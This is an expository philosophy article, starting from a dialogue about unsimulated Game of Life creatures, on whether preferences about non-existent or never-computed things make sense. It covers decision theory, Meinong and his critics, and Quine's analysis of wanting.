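# Preferences over things that do not exist, and caring about computations that are never run

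## What it is to prefer, to exist and to be run

Preferences over things that do not exist are a topic in philosophy and in decision theory, the study of how people's choices ought to fit their beliefs and desires. Such preferences are common. People hunt for treasure that nobody buried and regret careers they never had. Some also say they care what a computer program would do if someone ran it, though nobody ever does. Philosophers disagree about what these attitudes concern and whether they make sense, and decision theorists disagree about whether they should influence what anyone does.

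In 2014 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant wrote a short dialogue that raises most of the difficulties. It concerns the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each live or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and the number of live cells among its eight neighbours. Someone picks a starting pattern, and everything after that follows from the rule.

One speaker, A, claims that a square of 2,791 by 2,791 live cells eventually produces creatures with language and a civilisation. Garrabrant adds that this is untrue, so the reader has to suppose that some pattern does it. A and colleagues have simulated the creatures' history up to a crisis at about step 1.58 quadrillion. Someone in that world has worked out a doomsday device that would empty the grid, and others are trying to stop it. The second speaker, B, hopes they succeed.

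A then changes the story. First the project goes secret, so B will never learn the ending, but B still hopes the creatures live. Then the project stops, so no computer will ever work out the next step. B still hopes they survive, and explains that the hope is about what follows from the mathematical laws of their world. Finally, A supposes that the whole story was a lie and nobody ran any of it. B would still rather that life arose from the simple starting conditions than from a complicated alternative. A is baffled at first but ends up half agreeing. A has such wishes too, but finds them negligible compared with wishes about what really exists. B answers that this "existence" is not a real thing, which is a much larger claim than the hope requires.

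It is hard to say at which step, if any, B goes wrong. Secrecy alone seems harmless, since people care how their grandchildren will fare after they die. The later steps are stranger, and judging them requires defining some terms.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. Because the ranking is the agent's own, B's preference for the creatures' survival does not imply that their survival is better in any impersonal sense. B's hope contains a preference, even though a hope does not appear to be comparative, because B ranks the creatures' surviving above their dying out.

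In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter definition of preference, based on choice alone, without reference to mental states. Under this definition, B has no preference about the creatures, whatever B says, because B has nothing to choose between. Economists have largely not adopted so strict a definition, and it fits ordinary attitudes badly. A person with a lottery ticket prefers winning to losing, although nobody can choose the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains a person's choices, if there are any.

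A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the agent's ranking is complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z). Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. On their view, a person can have no opinion about creatures in an unrun Game of Life without being irrational.

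Numbers that only rank options don't show how far apart the options are in preference. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure how close Bangkok comes to Cardiff by offering a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raising the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally be given 1, 4 and 5, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. So no option has a utility on its own, including the option "the creatures never exist".

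Expected utility extends the method to choices under uncertainty. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, considers whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The boat is seaworthy or it is not, with a chance of one half each. A year afloat without storm damage has a utility of 200, a year afloat with storm damage 20, and staying in her home town 100 either way. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results:

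EU(boat) = 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110

EU(home) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

So she should go. Suppose she goes and the boat holds. The storm damage never happens, but it counted in her decision and could have reversed it. If she had put its utility at −20, the boat would have scored 90 and she should have stayed at home.

### Outcomes, propositions and possible worlds

An outcome, in this scheme, is what results from an act together with a state of the world, meaning the conditions outside the agent's control. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made this layout standard, wanted outcomes to cover everything that might happen to the person. The creatures' fate is not something that happens to B, so Savage's wording excludes it from B's outcomes. James Joyce, a later decision theorist, set a wider rule, which Thoma also reports. If an agent would prefer an outcome with some circumstance present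 to the same outcome without it, a description that omits the circumstance is incomplete. By this rule, the description of every outcome of every choice B makes must include what happens to the creatures. Joyce's rule seems better here, because Savage's wording would also exclude what happens to B's grandchildren after B's death.

Richard Jeffrey went further and treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. "The boat suffers storm damage" and "Le bateau subit des dégâts de tempête" express the same proposition. Philosophers often model a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is the way things are. In other possible worlds, species that in fact survived died out, and children who were in fact never conceived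 were born (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*).

On this model, a person who prefers tea to coffee ranks worlds in which they drink tea above otherwise similar worlds in which they drink coffee. If they then choose the tea, one of the outcomes they ranked, drinking coffee, never happens. They can still rank the two outcomes after finishing the tea, for example by wishing it had been coffee while knowing that it was not. They may also prefer coffee to cocoa, in which case neither of the outcomes they rank happens.

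B's attitude concerns something non-actual that B cannot affect, but neither fact alone makes it peculiar. The tea drinker's case is still different, because the drinker and the coffee both exist. Only the state of affairs in which this person drinks that coffee is missing, or, as philosophers say, does not *obtain*. The creatures in the Game of Life do not themselves exist, and if nobody runs the pattern, there seems to be nobody for whom things could go well or badly. The fact that we all rank states of affairs that do not obtain therefore does not by itself show that we may all care for those who do not exist.

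### Ways of not existing

"Does not exist" can mean several things, and any of them can apply to the creatures, depending on how one tells the story. Most of the examples in the middle column below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006).

| Kind | Ordinary example | In the Game of Life story |
|---|---|---|
| Past or future | Socrates; the first female pope, if there is to be one | Creatures that lived and died in the part of the simulation that ran |
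| Fictional | Pegasus | The creatures as characters in Garrabrant's dialogue |
| Merely possible | A child whom nobody conceived | A continued run on the computers that A's colleagues stopped |
| Impossible | The round square | Whichever ending does not follow from the rule and the starting pattern |
| Abstract, with no physical counterpart | A tune that nobody ever plays or writes down | The rule and the starting pattern themselves, if nobody runs them |

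Concern for future people is the case most often mistaken for concern for the non-existent. Most people think it wrong to leave radioactive waste for later generations to deal with, but those generations will exist, so this doesn't show that everyone already gives weight to the non-existent. Nor does it establish the further claim, held by some philosophers, that people who never exist at any time also matter morally.

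Comparing computations that are never run to fiction is misleading in another way. An author can choose what happens to a character, and questions that a story leaves open may have no answer, but nobody can choose whether a given Game of Life pattern dies out. Mistaken ideas are not always fictions either. The astronomer Le Verrier postulated a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. It does not exist, but he proposed it as a hypothesis about the sky.

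The missing part of the simulation is merely possible, because the computers could have stayed on. But its ending is fixed, because under the rule the same start always leads to the same later steps. If that start leads to the doomsday device going off, there is no possible world in which it leads to the creatures' survival under the same rule, just as there is none in which 7 and 5 make 13. B does not know how the simulation would end, so for all B can tell, B is hoping for something logically impossible.

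### Program, run and output

A program is a set of instructions. A run is a physical process, with a date and a place, that carries out those instructions on some input. The output is the result the instructions yield for that input.

A laptop and a child with a pencil can both run the program "add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*" with 100 as the input. These are two runs of the same program, and its output for that input is 5,050. If the child slips and writes 5,051, that run has gone wrong, but the program's output is still 5,050. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same output without running the program, since 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050. A Game of Life pattern may never halt, so for the creatures "the output" has to mean the state of the grid at a stated step.

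An unrun computation is a fully specified program and input that no physical process ever executes. Writing the program down does not count as executing it. People disagree about whether such a program has an output or would only have had one if somebody had run it.

In these terms, A and B are partly talking past each other. When A says that the creatures won't survive because nobody is simulating them any more, A takes survival to be an event in a run. B takes it to be part of the output, which is what the laws lead to whether or not a machine computes it. Early in the dialogue, B also wishes, for the creatures' own sake, that they live long and happy lives. This sympathy is separate from an interest in runs or outputs. Someone could want the computers back on without caring about the outcome, or could want the laws to lead to a beautiful outcome, as one might want a conjecture to be true,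 without feeling sympathy for anyone.

### Four questions about B's hope

Philosophers have long held that mental states like B's hope are directed at something, so that to hope is always to hope for something. Searching is also directed at something, but Ponce de León searched for the fountain of youth, which did not exist. Some philosophers conclude that he stood in a relation to a non-existent fountain. Others deny that searching or hoping is a genuine relation between a person and a thing, so no such thing has to exist. The object of B's hope could also be a proposition, such as that the pattern leads to survival, which B can entertain whether or not it is true.

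If the hope is about the creatures, it matters whether they can have properties without existing. A describes them as inventive and under threat, and B hopes that their lives are happy. It is natural to say that Pegasus is a flying horse and not a flying dog, which suggests that something can have properties without existing. But it is also natural to think that something must exist to be happy. Those who take the hope to be about a proposition do not have to settle this, since a proposition about the creatures' happiness need not contain anything happy.

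B's preference for the creatures' survival is a fact about B. It does not settle whether their survival would be good for them or would make anything better, and B could be mistaken about either. Granting that the creatures have properties does not settle these questions either. A philosopher might accept that Pegasus truly has wings and still see no reason to care whether he is fed.

Finally, an agent may have to choose when she already knows that the thing in question is not actual. The usual practice is to *update*, which means setting aside the possibilities that new information rules out. When the sailor learns that her boat is sound, the chance of damage falls to zero, her sum becomes 1 × 200 + 0 × 20 = 200, and the value she gave to storm damage no longer affects the result. Some decision theorists think that an agent should in certain cases keep giving weight to possibilities she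 knows did not happen, and they have built thought experiments to support this view.

B's case differs from the sailor's because B can find out that nobody ran the program and still know no more about where the laws lead. Suppose B thinks survival has an even chance of being the output and values it at an extra 100 units of utility. That adds 50 to the expected utility of every act open to B. If B were deciding about the boat, the comparison would be 160 against 150 instead of 110 against 100, and B would still sail. Unless something connects B's acts with the program's output, B can sincerely hold the preference without ever acting differently because of it.

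## The view that non-existent things have properties

B hopes that the creatures in the Game of Life survive. On the simplest account, this hope is about the creatures themselves, who are inventive and in danger even though they do not exist. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong gave the best-known version of this kind of account, and most English-speaking philosophers dismiss it. The logician Graham Priest (2024), in *Actual Properties of Fictional Objects*, reports that they think it "only slightly shy of insanity". He defends a version of it and finds their usual arguments against it lame. Simons (1998), in *Meinong, Alexius (1853–1920)*, is more neutral but agrees that Meinong's views have been hard to refute decisively.

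### The case for non-existent objects

In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano argued that every mental act is about something. Philosophers call this feature *intentionality*, though it has no special connection with intending. Brentano later denied that being about something is a genuine relation, to allow for cases like Ponce de León's search for the fountain of youth.

Meinong started from Brentano's psychology but reached the opposite conclusion. He taught at the University of Graz from 1882 until his death in 1920 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexius Meinong*, founded the first psychological laboratory in Austria-Hungary. In 1904 he published a theory in which every mental state has an object, which may or may not exist. On this theory, when Ponce de León wanted to find the Fountain of Youth, the object of his desire was a non-existent fountain.

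Brentano's answer handles the puzzles about desire and searching as well as Meinong's theory does, and with fewer assumptions. But Meinong's followers can point to several other puzzles that his theory also solves. One concerns the sentence "Pegasus does not exist". If it is true, it means something, and so does each word in it. If the name "Pegasus" means something, it presumably names something. But if it names something, that thing seems to exist, and the sentence is false. Meinong's followers reject the last step, because they hold that a name can name something that does not exist.

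Fiction raises a similar difficulty. "Pegasus is a flying horse" seems true, and one can explain why without supposing that there is a Pegasus by reading it as short for "According to Greek myth, Pegasus is a flying horse". But "Pegasus is a character from Greek mythology" is also true, and adding "according to Greek myth" makes it false, because in the myth he is a living horse. Relations to the dead are harder to explain without non-existent objects. A woman is still her grandmother's granddaughter after the grandmother has died, but she could not be if relations held only between things that exist now. A Meinongian can say that the grandmother no longer exists but is still something to which people can be related.

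The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that each of these puzzles has other solutions, but concludes that, as far as anyone knows, only accepting non-existent objects solves them all in the same way. This is the best argument for the view, but it depends on the assumption that the puzzles need the same solution, and they may not. The grandmother existed, and an ordinary chain of causes connects her granddaughter to her, but no such chain connects Ponce de León to the fountain, or B to creatures that nobody simulated.

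### Meinong's two principles

Meinong's theory depends on two claims that are easily confused. The *independence principle* is that an object can have properties whether or not it exists. The *characterisation principle* is that an object described as having certain properties does have them. The first principle allows a golden mountain to be golden even though it does not exist, and the second implies that it is golden and a mountain, because that is how we described it. Meinong meant this literally. He held that the golden mountain is as much a mountain as the Matterhorn, although it does not exist.

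Someone could accept the independence principle alone. They might say that the golden mountain has some properties, such as being a favourite example of philosophers, while denying that it is made of gold.

Meinong also held that an object corresponds to every set of properties. There is an object whose only property is being blue. It has no shape or size, and it could not exist because everything that exists has infinitely many properties. Philosophers call such objects *incomplete*. Other non-existent objects are complete, such as someone exactly like a particular brown-eyed woman except that she has green eyes and whatever other differences follow from that.

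B's creatures could be either incomplete or complete objects. A describes them in a few sentences, and an object with only the properties in those sentences would be incomplete, with no definite number of inhabitants. But a starting pattern and the rule together determine the state of every cell at every step. If B's hope is about the creatures that the pattern and rule determine, and not just those A describes, those creatures have many features that neither speaker has thought of.

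### Russell's objections

Bertrand Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, objected that Meinong's objects are "apt to infringe the law of contradiction", the law that nothing both has and lacks the same property. The round square, for example, is round and square, and what is square is not round, so it is both round and not round. Treating this as a violation of geometry rather than logic would help Meinong little, because his theory also includes an object explicitly described as round and not round. He replied instead that the law of contradiction holds only for things that exist, and the round square cannot exist.

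This reply is more plausible than it sounds, because the law of non-contradiction still applies to everything that exists, and round squares do not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell accepted the reply but raised a different objection about the *existent* golden mountain. Meinong treated existence as a property, so there should be an object described as golden, a mountain and existent. By the characterisation principle, it has all three properties. It follows that a golden mountain exists, which is false. Meinong could not repeat his earlier reply, because his theory now implied that the object exists, and he agreed that the law holds for existing things.

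Priest shows that the characterisation principle proves more than the existence of things. According to the principle, something described as "identical with itself, and such that the moon is made of cheese" fits that description, so the moon is made of cheese. The same argument would prove any other statement, so nobody can accept the principle without restriction, whether or not they believe in non-existent objects.

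But some cases of the principle are plainly true, such as "a thing that is a federal capital of Australia is a federal capital of Australia". The mathematician David Hilbert's version applies only where some existing thing fits the description, as Canberra does here, so it does not cover the golden mountain. A Meinongian cannot simply widen the condition to "where something fits the description, existent or not", because whether the non-existent golden mountain fits its description is the question at issue. Meinong's successors therefore needed some other restriction, and three have been worked out in detail.

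### Nuclear and extranuclear properties

In 1980, Terence Parsons restricted the characterisation principle so that a description can confer only *nuclear* properties. The distinction between nuclear and *extranuclear* properties came from Ernst Mally, a student of Meinong's, and Meinong adopted it. Nuclear properties make up an object's nature. Parsons's examples include being blue, being tall, being golden, being a mountain and kicking Socrates. Extranuclear properties lie outside that nature. Parsons lists four groups: ontological ones such as existing or being fictional, modal ones such as being possible, intentional ones such as being worshipped by someone, and technical ones such as being complete.

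The plain golden mountain is still golden and a mountain, and it has whatever other nuclear properties those two imply, probably including being a material thing. There are two ways to treat the existent golden mountain. Richard Routley, an early defender of non-existent objects, and the philosopher Dale Jacquette say that existence cannot be part of an object's nature because it is extranuclear, so there is no such object as the existent golden mountain. Parsons follows Meinong in giving existence a "watered-down" nuclear counterpart. On his account, the existent golden mountain has watered-down existence but not full existence, which is consistent. But it is hard to say what watered-down existence is, other than whatever is needed to avoid Russell's objection.

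The distinction is less helpful with the round square. Roundness and squareness are both nuclear properties, so the round square still has both. Someone who adds only this distinction to Meinong's view still needs his reply that the law of contradiction applies only to things that exist.

Priest (2024), in *Non-Existence*, says Parsons and Routley led the revival of Meinong's ideas, but he thinks their distinction between nuclear and extranuclear properties fails. Neither of them defined "nuclear"; they gave examples and left readers to work out the meaning. Philosophers who use the distinction also sometimes classify the same property differently. For example, Parsons classifies being thought about as extranuclear, while Jacquette classifies it as nuclear.

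Priest also objects to what the theory implies about stories. Parsons and Routley hold that a character actually has whatever nuclear properties it has in a story. Sherlock Holmes would then actually be a detective who lived at 221B Baker Street, but we know that no detective lived there. Conan Doyle used "Baker Street" with its ordinary meaning, just as he did "revolver", so one can't avoid the problem by saying that he was writing about a fictional double of the street. This objection is the more damaging of the two, because the theory as it stands implies something false about a London street, whereas someone might still find the missing definition.

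### Encoding and exemplifying

In 1983, Edward Zalta distinguished two ways of having the same property. An ordinary mountain *exemplifies* being a mountain, which is what we normally mean when we say that it is one. The golden mountain only *encodes* being a mountain. The property is part of the description that picks the object out, as being a widow might be part of the description of a role in a play. Pegasus encodes being a horse and having wings, but he exemplifies other properties, such as being a character in Greek mythology.

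On Zalta's theory, the round square encodes being round and being square. It exemplifies neither, so it is not round and no contradiction follows. It does exemplify other properties, such as having been thought about by Russell. The existent golden mountain encodes existing, being golden and being a mountain. Since encoding a property does not imply exemplifying it, it does not follow that a golden mountain exists. Zalta can use one explanation for both of Russell's examples, where Parsons needs two, and he does not have to limit the law of contradiction.

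These objects, however, are no longer what Meinong had in mind. Something that encodes being a horse is not a horse but an abstract object, neither mental nor located in space and time. That fits fictional characters rather well, but it fits fear and desire badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is psychologically impossible for someone who fears the devil to be fearing an abstract object, since abstract objects cannot harm anyone.

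One possible answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nonexistent Objects* credits to an anonymous referee, is that people who fear the devil may fear something abstract and harmless that they take to be dangerous, just as a person can fear a harmless snake they believe is poisonous. The encyclopedia rejects the comparison because the person is thinking of a real snake and is wrong about its venom, while people who fear the devil are not thinking of an abstract object and mistaking it for a concrete one.

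The difficulty is clearer with wanting than with fear. If the object of Ponce de León's desire was something that encodes restoring youth, then what he wanted was there all along, and it was of no use to him. He wanted a fountain that exemplifies restoring youth, but Zalta's theory guarantees only an object that encodes it.

### Properties at other worlds

Priest's solution is to let an object have its described properties in some other world. He calls the general view that some objects do not exist *noneism*, a word he took from Routley, who later changed his surname to Sylvan. Routley himself relied on the nuclear distinction instead. Francesco Berto has defended a theory similar to Priest's.

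Priest adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. All these worlds share one set of objects, though different objects exist at different worlds. When we describe an object, we envisage a situation, and the object has the described properties at the worlds where that situation is realised. Holmes is a detective at the worlds that match Doyle's stories. Doyle left many details open, so there are many such worlds, and Holmes is right-handed at some and left-handed at others.

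The worlds where the Holmes stories are true need not be the same as the worlds where Holmes exists. He also exists at worlds where he became a doctor rather than a detective, and someone could write a story about an object that does not exist even within the story.

On Priest's view, the round square is round and square at impossible worlds, where the law of contradiction fails. (Impossible worlds have other uses, such as reasoning about what would follow if a false theorem were true.) At the actual world the round square is neither round nor square, because a thing has to exist to have a shape. The existent golden mountain is golden, a mountain and existent at the worlds that match its description, but it does not exist at the actual world. This is not a contradiction, because it exists and fails to exist at different worlds. Priest can therefore apply the characterisation principle to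 every description. The proof that the moon is made of cheese now shows only that it is made of cheese at some world.

The theory gives up much of the independence principle, because non-existent objects cannot have, at the actual world, any property that requires existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Priest has no general account of which properties require existence, which is close to his own complaint against Parsons. Connolly (2024) argues in *Modal Meinongianism doesn’t exist* that the theory's way of telling imaginary entities apart does not rule out that Jane Austen's Emma Woodhouse is Batman.

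### Wanting as a relation

On this view, non-existent objects have some properties at the actual world. Priest has thought about Holmes, so Holmes has the actual property of having been thought about by Priest, even though Holmes does not exist. But if Gladstone had kicked Holmes, Holmes would have had to exist, because being kicked involves taking part in a causal process.

Priest's example is thinking, but wanting fits the same pattern. A person can want something without any causal contact with it, so the wanted thing need not exist. The relation is the same if it does exist. Someone who wants a horse that, unknown to them, died last week is in the same kind of state as someone who wants a living horse.

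On this view, Ponce de León actually wanted a particular object. In the worlds that match what he had in mind, it is a fountain that restores youth, but in the actual world it is not a fountain, because fountains have to exist. This sounds odd, but it explains his disappointment better than Zalta's theory does. He wanted the actual world to contain the fountain he imagined, but the object is a fountain only in other worlds.

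In the same way, B's creatures actually have the property of being hoped for, though this is a fact about them only in the thin sense that being famous is a fact about Holmes. It gives B's hope an object but doesn't give the creatures any welfare, because whether anything goes well or badly for them depends on properties of another kind.

### Whether an imagined sufferer is in pain

Suppose someone imagines a shepherd in agony with a broken leg, but no such shepherd exists. Whether anyone is in agony depends on which theory is right. The published accounts by Priest and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discuss horses, detectives and mountains but do not apply the theories to pain, so the consequences for the shepherd are inferences. The closest claim in the encyclopedia is Rivka Weinberg's 2013 argument that having interests depends on existing, though she was writing about possible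 people in general.

Meinong's original theory holds that for every set of properties there is an object that has them, so the shepherd is literally in agony, just as the golden mountain is literally golden. This is a weaker reason to care about him than it first appears, because the theory also gives each real person a non-existent near-double with a toothache. A dentist can treat the real person, but there will still be an object just like that person with the toothache untreated.

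In this theory, an object that starts or stops existing keeps all its other properties. This implies that if a patient dies in agony, the agony does not end, and that bringing a child into a life of pain adds no pain to what there already was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it against Meinong that dying would change so little about a person. The objection is much stronger when applied to pain, because nearly everyone who cares about suffering thinks it matters whether the suffering exists.

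Parsons's theory, at least in its simple form, also implies that the shepherd is actually in pain if being in pain is a nuclear property. It seems to be one, since it is not ontological, modal, intentional or technical in his sense, and seems to belong with nuclear properties such as being tall and kicking Socrates. Parsons can avoid this result by giving every nuclear property a full-strength extranuclear partner, as he does elsewhere in his book. The shepherd then has only the nuclear kind of pain, while a real patient has the full kind too. Just as a thing with only nuclear mountainhood is not a mountain in the usual sense, the shepherd would not be in pain in the usual sense.

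On Zalta's view, the shepherd encodes being in agony, but this doesn't put him in agony, just as encoding being a horse doesn't make something a horse. He is an abstract object, so he has no mind and can't suffer.

On Priest's theory, the shepherd is literally in agony at the worlds that match the description, but not at the actual world, provided that being in agony requires existing. It probably does, by the reasoning that Priest uses about kicking, since the pain of a broken leg is part of a causal process. However, Priest allows that people may reasonably disagree about which properties require existence. He asks whether Holmes is actually right-handed, or even a person, and sets out six possible answers without endorsing any. One is that every such question has a true answer that nobody could ever discover, though Priest is uncomfortable with undiscoverable facts even about handedness.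 If pain did not require existence, this answer would mean that non-existent people might actually be suffering with no possible sign of it.

The shepherd is still in agony at another world, but when deciding what matters, this seems to add little to the claim that someone could have been in agony, which philosophers who reject non-existent objects also accept. He is also comfortable at other worlds, and nothing anyone does here changes what happens at any of them. A person might nonetheless think his agony at another world is enough to justify concern.

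Meinong's original theory gives the strongest reason to care about non-existent things, but Russell's objections defeat it. The more successful repairs deny that a non-existent object has its described properties both in the actual world and in the ordinary sense. The shepherd's pain would have given him a claim on anyone only if he had it in that way.

Priest's theory raises a further difficulty for B's hope that the rule leads to the creatures' survival. If the rule in fact leads to the doomsday device going off, then the worlds where the same start and rule lead to survival are impossible, but Priest's theory includes impossible worlds. So whatever the rule leads to, the creatures survive at some worlds and perish at others, and B cannot be hoping merely that they survive at some world.

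## The view that only what exists has properties

The alternative to Meinong's view is that there are no non-existent creatures, fountains or mountains, and that nothing can be golden or in danger without existing. Philosophers who hold this have to explain how "The golden mountain does not exist" can be true when there is no mountain for it to be about, and what Ponce de León wanted if there was no fountain for him to want. Most of them start from a method that Bertrand Russell published in 1905.

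### Russell's analysis of the golden mountain

Meinong argued that a denial of existence must be about something. Russell (1959) recalls in *My Philosophical Development* that this argument convinced him until he worked out his theory of descriptions.

The theory concerns phrases of the form "the so-and-so". Russell held that such a phrase has no meaning by itself, only the whole sentence does, and that the phrase disappears when we write out the sentence's meaning in full. For example, "The author of *Waverley* was a man" becomes "Exactly one thing wrote *Waverley*, and that thing was a man".

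Law (2012), in *bertrand russell names and descriptions*, applies this to the golden mountain. "The golden mountain exists" makes two claims:

1. At least one thing is a golden mountain.
2. At most one thing is a golden mountain.

"The golden mountain does not exist" denies that both claims are true. Since nothing is a golden mountain, claim 1 is false, so the denial is true. If G stands for being golden and M for being a mountain, the denial is:

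¬∃x(Gx ∧ Mx ∧ ∀y((Gy ∧ My) → y = x))

The formula is about all the things there are, and it is true because none of them is the only golden mountain. No part of it names a golden mountain. In 1959 Russell gave a shorter version, that "x is golden and a mountain" is false for every x. If there were two golden mountains, the longer version would still be true, because neither would be the only one, but the shorter version would be false.

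The analysis also removes Meinong's reason for thinking that the golden mountain is golden. On this analysis, "The golden mountain is golden" means that exactly one thing is a golden mountain and that it is golden, which is false. "The golden mountain is not golden" can mean that exactly one thing is a golden mountain and that it is not golden, which is also false, or only that "The golden mountain is golden" is false, which is true.

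The name "Pegasus" is harder to handle because it isn't a description. In *On What There Is*, Quine (1948) proposed replacing it with one, such as "the winged horse that was captured by Bellerophon". If no description came to mind, he was willing to invent a verb and use "the thing that pegasizes".

But names do not seem to work like descriptions. If "Cain" simply meant "the man who killed Abel", Cain could not have failed to kill Abel, yet someone else might have done it. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga therefore put the actual world into the description, so that "Cain" picks out whoever killed Abel in the actual world. As Matthew Davidson points out in his introduction to Plantinga's *Essays in the Metaphysics of Modality* (2003), this oddly implies that if nobody in fact killed Abel, "Cain is tall" is false and could not have been true.

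### Quine's men in the doorway

Russell's analysis shows that we can deny that a thing exists without first supposing that there is such a thing. It does not show that there are no non-existent things, and Quine argued for that claim separately. He invented an opponent, Wyman, who believes that Pegasus is a possible thing that happens not to be actual. Quine asked Wyman whether the possible fat man in a certain doorway and the possible bald man in the same doorway are one man or two, how many possible men are in the doorway, and whether more of them are thin than fat. Quine thought these questions had no answers, and that it makes no sense to talk of things that we cannot call the same or different.

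His remedy was to apply "possibly" only to whole statements. "Possibly, there is a fat man in that doorway" can be true even if there is no possible man who stands in it.

Quine also argued that Wyman's reasoning would commit him to impossible things as well as possible ones. Wyman accepts Pegasus because he thinks denying Pegasus would otherwise be nonsense. By the same reasoning, he should accept the round square cupola on Berkeley College, which is not even possible. Wyman avoids this by calling the phrase "round square cupola" meaningless. Quine replied that there could then be no general test of whether a phrase means anything, because the logician Alonzo Church had proved that no general test can detect every contradiction.

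Quine's questions about the doorway are less of a problem for Meinong than for Wyman. Meinong has one object for every set of properties, so the object that is just fat and in the doorway differs from the one that is just bald and in the doorway. This puts infinitely many men in the doorway, which is hard to believe, but it answers Quine's question about how to count them. The questions are not much of a problem for the Game of Life creatures either. The starting pattern and the rule determine everything about the creatures, so we can tell them apart about as well as if a computer had run the pattern.

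### Wanting a sloop

In *On Denoting*, Russell noticed that the place of a description in a sentence about someone's state of mind affects what the sentence means. In his example, a guest tells a yacht's owner, "I thought your yacht was larger than it is", and the owner replies that it is not larger than it is. The guest meant that the yacht was smaller than he had expected, but the owner took him to have believed a contradiction.

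Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, found a similar ambiguity in "I want a sloop", a sloop being a kind of sailing boat. The speaker may want a certain boat, perhaps one she saw in the harbour. Quine called this the *relational* sense:

∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x)

Or she may want what Quine called "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. This is the *notional* sense:

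I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

The symbol ∃x means "there is something, x, such that". In the relational formula it comes before the wish, so the formula is true only if there is a sloop. In the notional formula it comes inside the wish, so the speaker wishes that there were a sloop she had, and she can wish this even if nobody has ever built one. Cohen (2008) observes that the formulas seem to differ only in where ∃x appears, much as the two meanings of "is not golden" differ in where "not" appears.

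Some languages mark the difference in their grammar. Quine's example is Spanish, in which "Procuro un perro que habla" means that there is a talking dog the speaker is looking for, whereas "Procuro un perro que hable" means that any talking dog would do. In English, adding "but no particular one" usually brings out the notional sense, as Crawford (2008) notes in an article also called *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*.

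On this account, Ponce de León wished that there were a fountain that restored youth and that he would find it. His wish was about the world, and it was unfulfilled because there was no such fountain. This explains his disappointment without appealing to a non-existent or abstract fountain.

The account still needs a way to distinguish wishes for different things that don't exist. A person can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins, even though neither exists. The class of unicorns and the class of griffins are both empty, and therefore the same class, so Quine concluded that the hunter must also be related to a property, such as finding a unicorn. He disliked relying on properties and propositions, which he called "creatures of darkness", and suggested using sentences instead. A mouse that fears a cat would then fear that a certain English sentence is true. Quine admitted that this was unnatural,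 but he didn't think that made it wrong. The view therefore avoids non-existent fountains but still requires abstract objects of some kind.

Quine also came to think that his relational formula was faulty. He imagined that Ralph has seen a man in a brown hat acting suspiciously and takes him for a spy. Ralph has also seen Ortcutt, a respected citizen, at the beach, and is sure that Ortcutt is not a spy. Ralph doesn't know that they are the same man. Whether Ralph thinks that this man is a spy seems to depend on how we describe him. In the same way, someone might long for the sloop she saw at sunset and refuse the one in a broker's advertisement, though they are the same boat. Quine therefore rewrote relational wanting as a relation between a person, a property such as being owned by that person, and an existing object that the person wants to have the property, so wanting a sloop in this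 sense still requires a real sloop.

### Whether a thing must exist to have properties

These paraphrases show that we can often do without non-existent objects. *Actualism* is the claim that there are not and could not be any such objects. *Serious actualism* is the stronger claim that nothing could have a property, or stand in a relation, without existing. It is stronger because it also covers things that exist but might not have. It implies that if Socrates had never existed, he would not have been wise, Greek or anything else.

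Many philosophers find serious actualism, the view that only what exists has properties, too obvious to need an argument. Masterman (2024), in *Serious Actualism and Nonexistence*, quotes Timothy Williamson, who asked, "How could a thing be propertied were there no such thing to be propertied?" Plantinga argued for the view from actualism, which holds that whatever there is exists. He reasoned that, necessarily, if anything has a property, then there is something that has it, so whatever has a property exists. He thought in 1979 that serious actualism follows from actualism, denied it in 1983 and affirmed it again in 1985.

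Masterman thinks the argument fails because it shows only that, in any possible world, the things that are there and have properties exist there. It does not rule out that Socrates, who belongs to our world, has some property at a world that does not contain him.

The philosopher Kit Fine argued that non-existence is a property a thing can have without existing. According to Fine, saying that Socrates has this property means only that he does not exist. Socrates might not have existed, and if he had not, he would have had the property without existing.

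Plantinga replies by distinguishing between saying that something has a property and denying that it has one. "Socrates is not tall" can mean that Socrates has the property of being non-tall, or just that it is false that he is tall. In a world without Socrates, only the denial is true. On his view, "Socrates does not exist" should also be read as a denial, so it doesn't attribute any property to Socrates.

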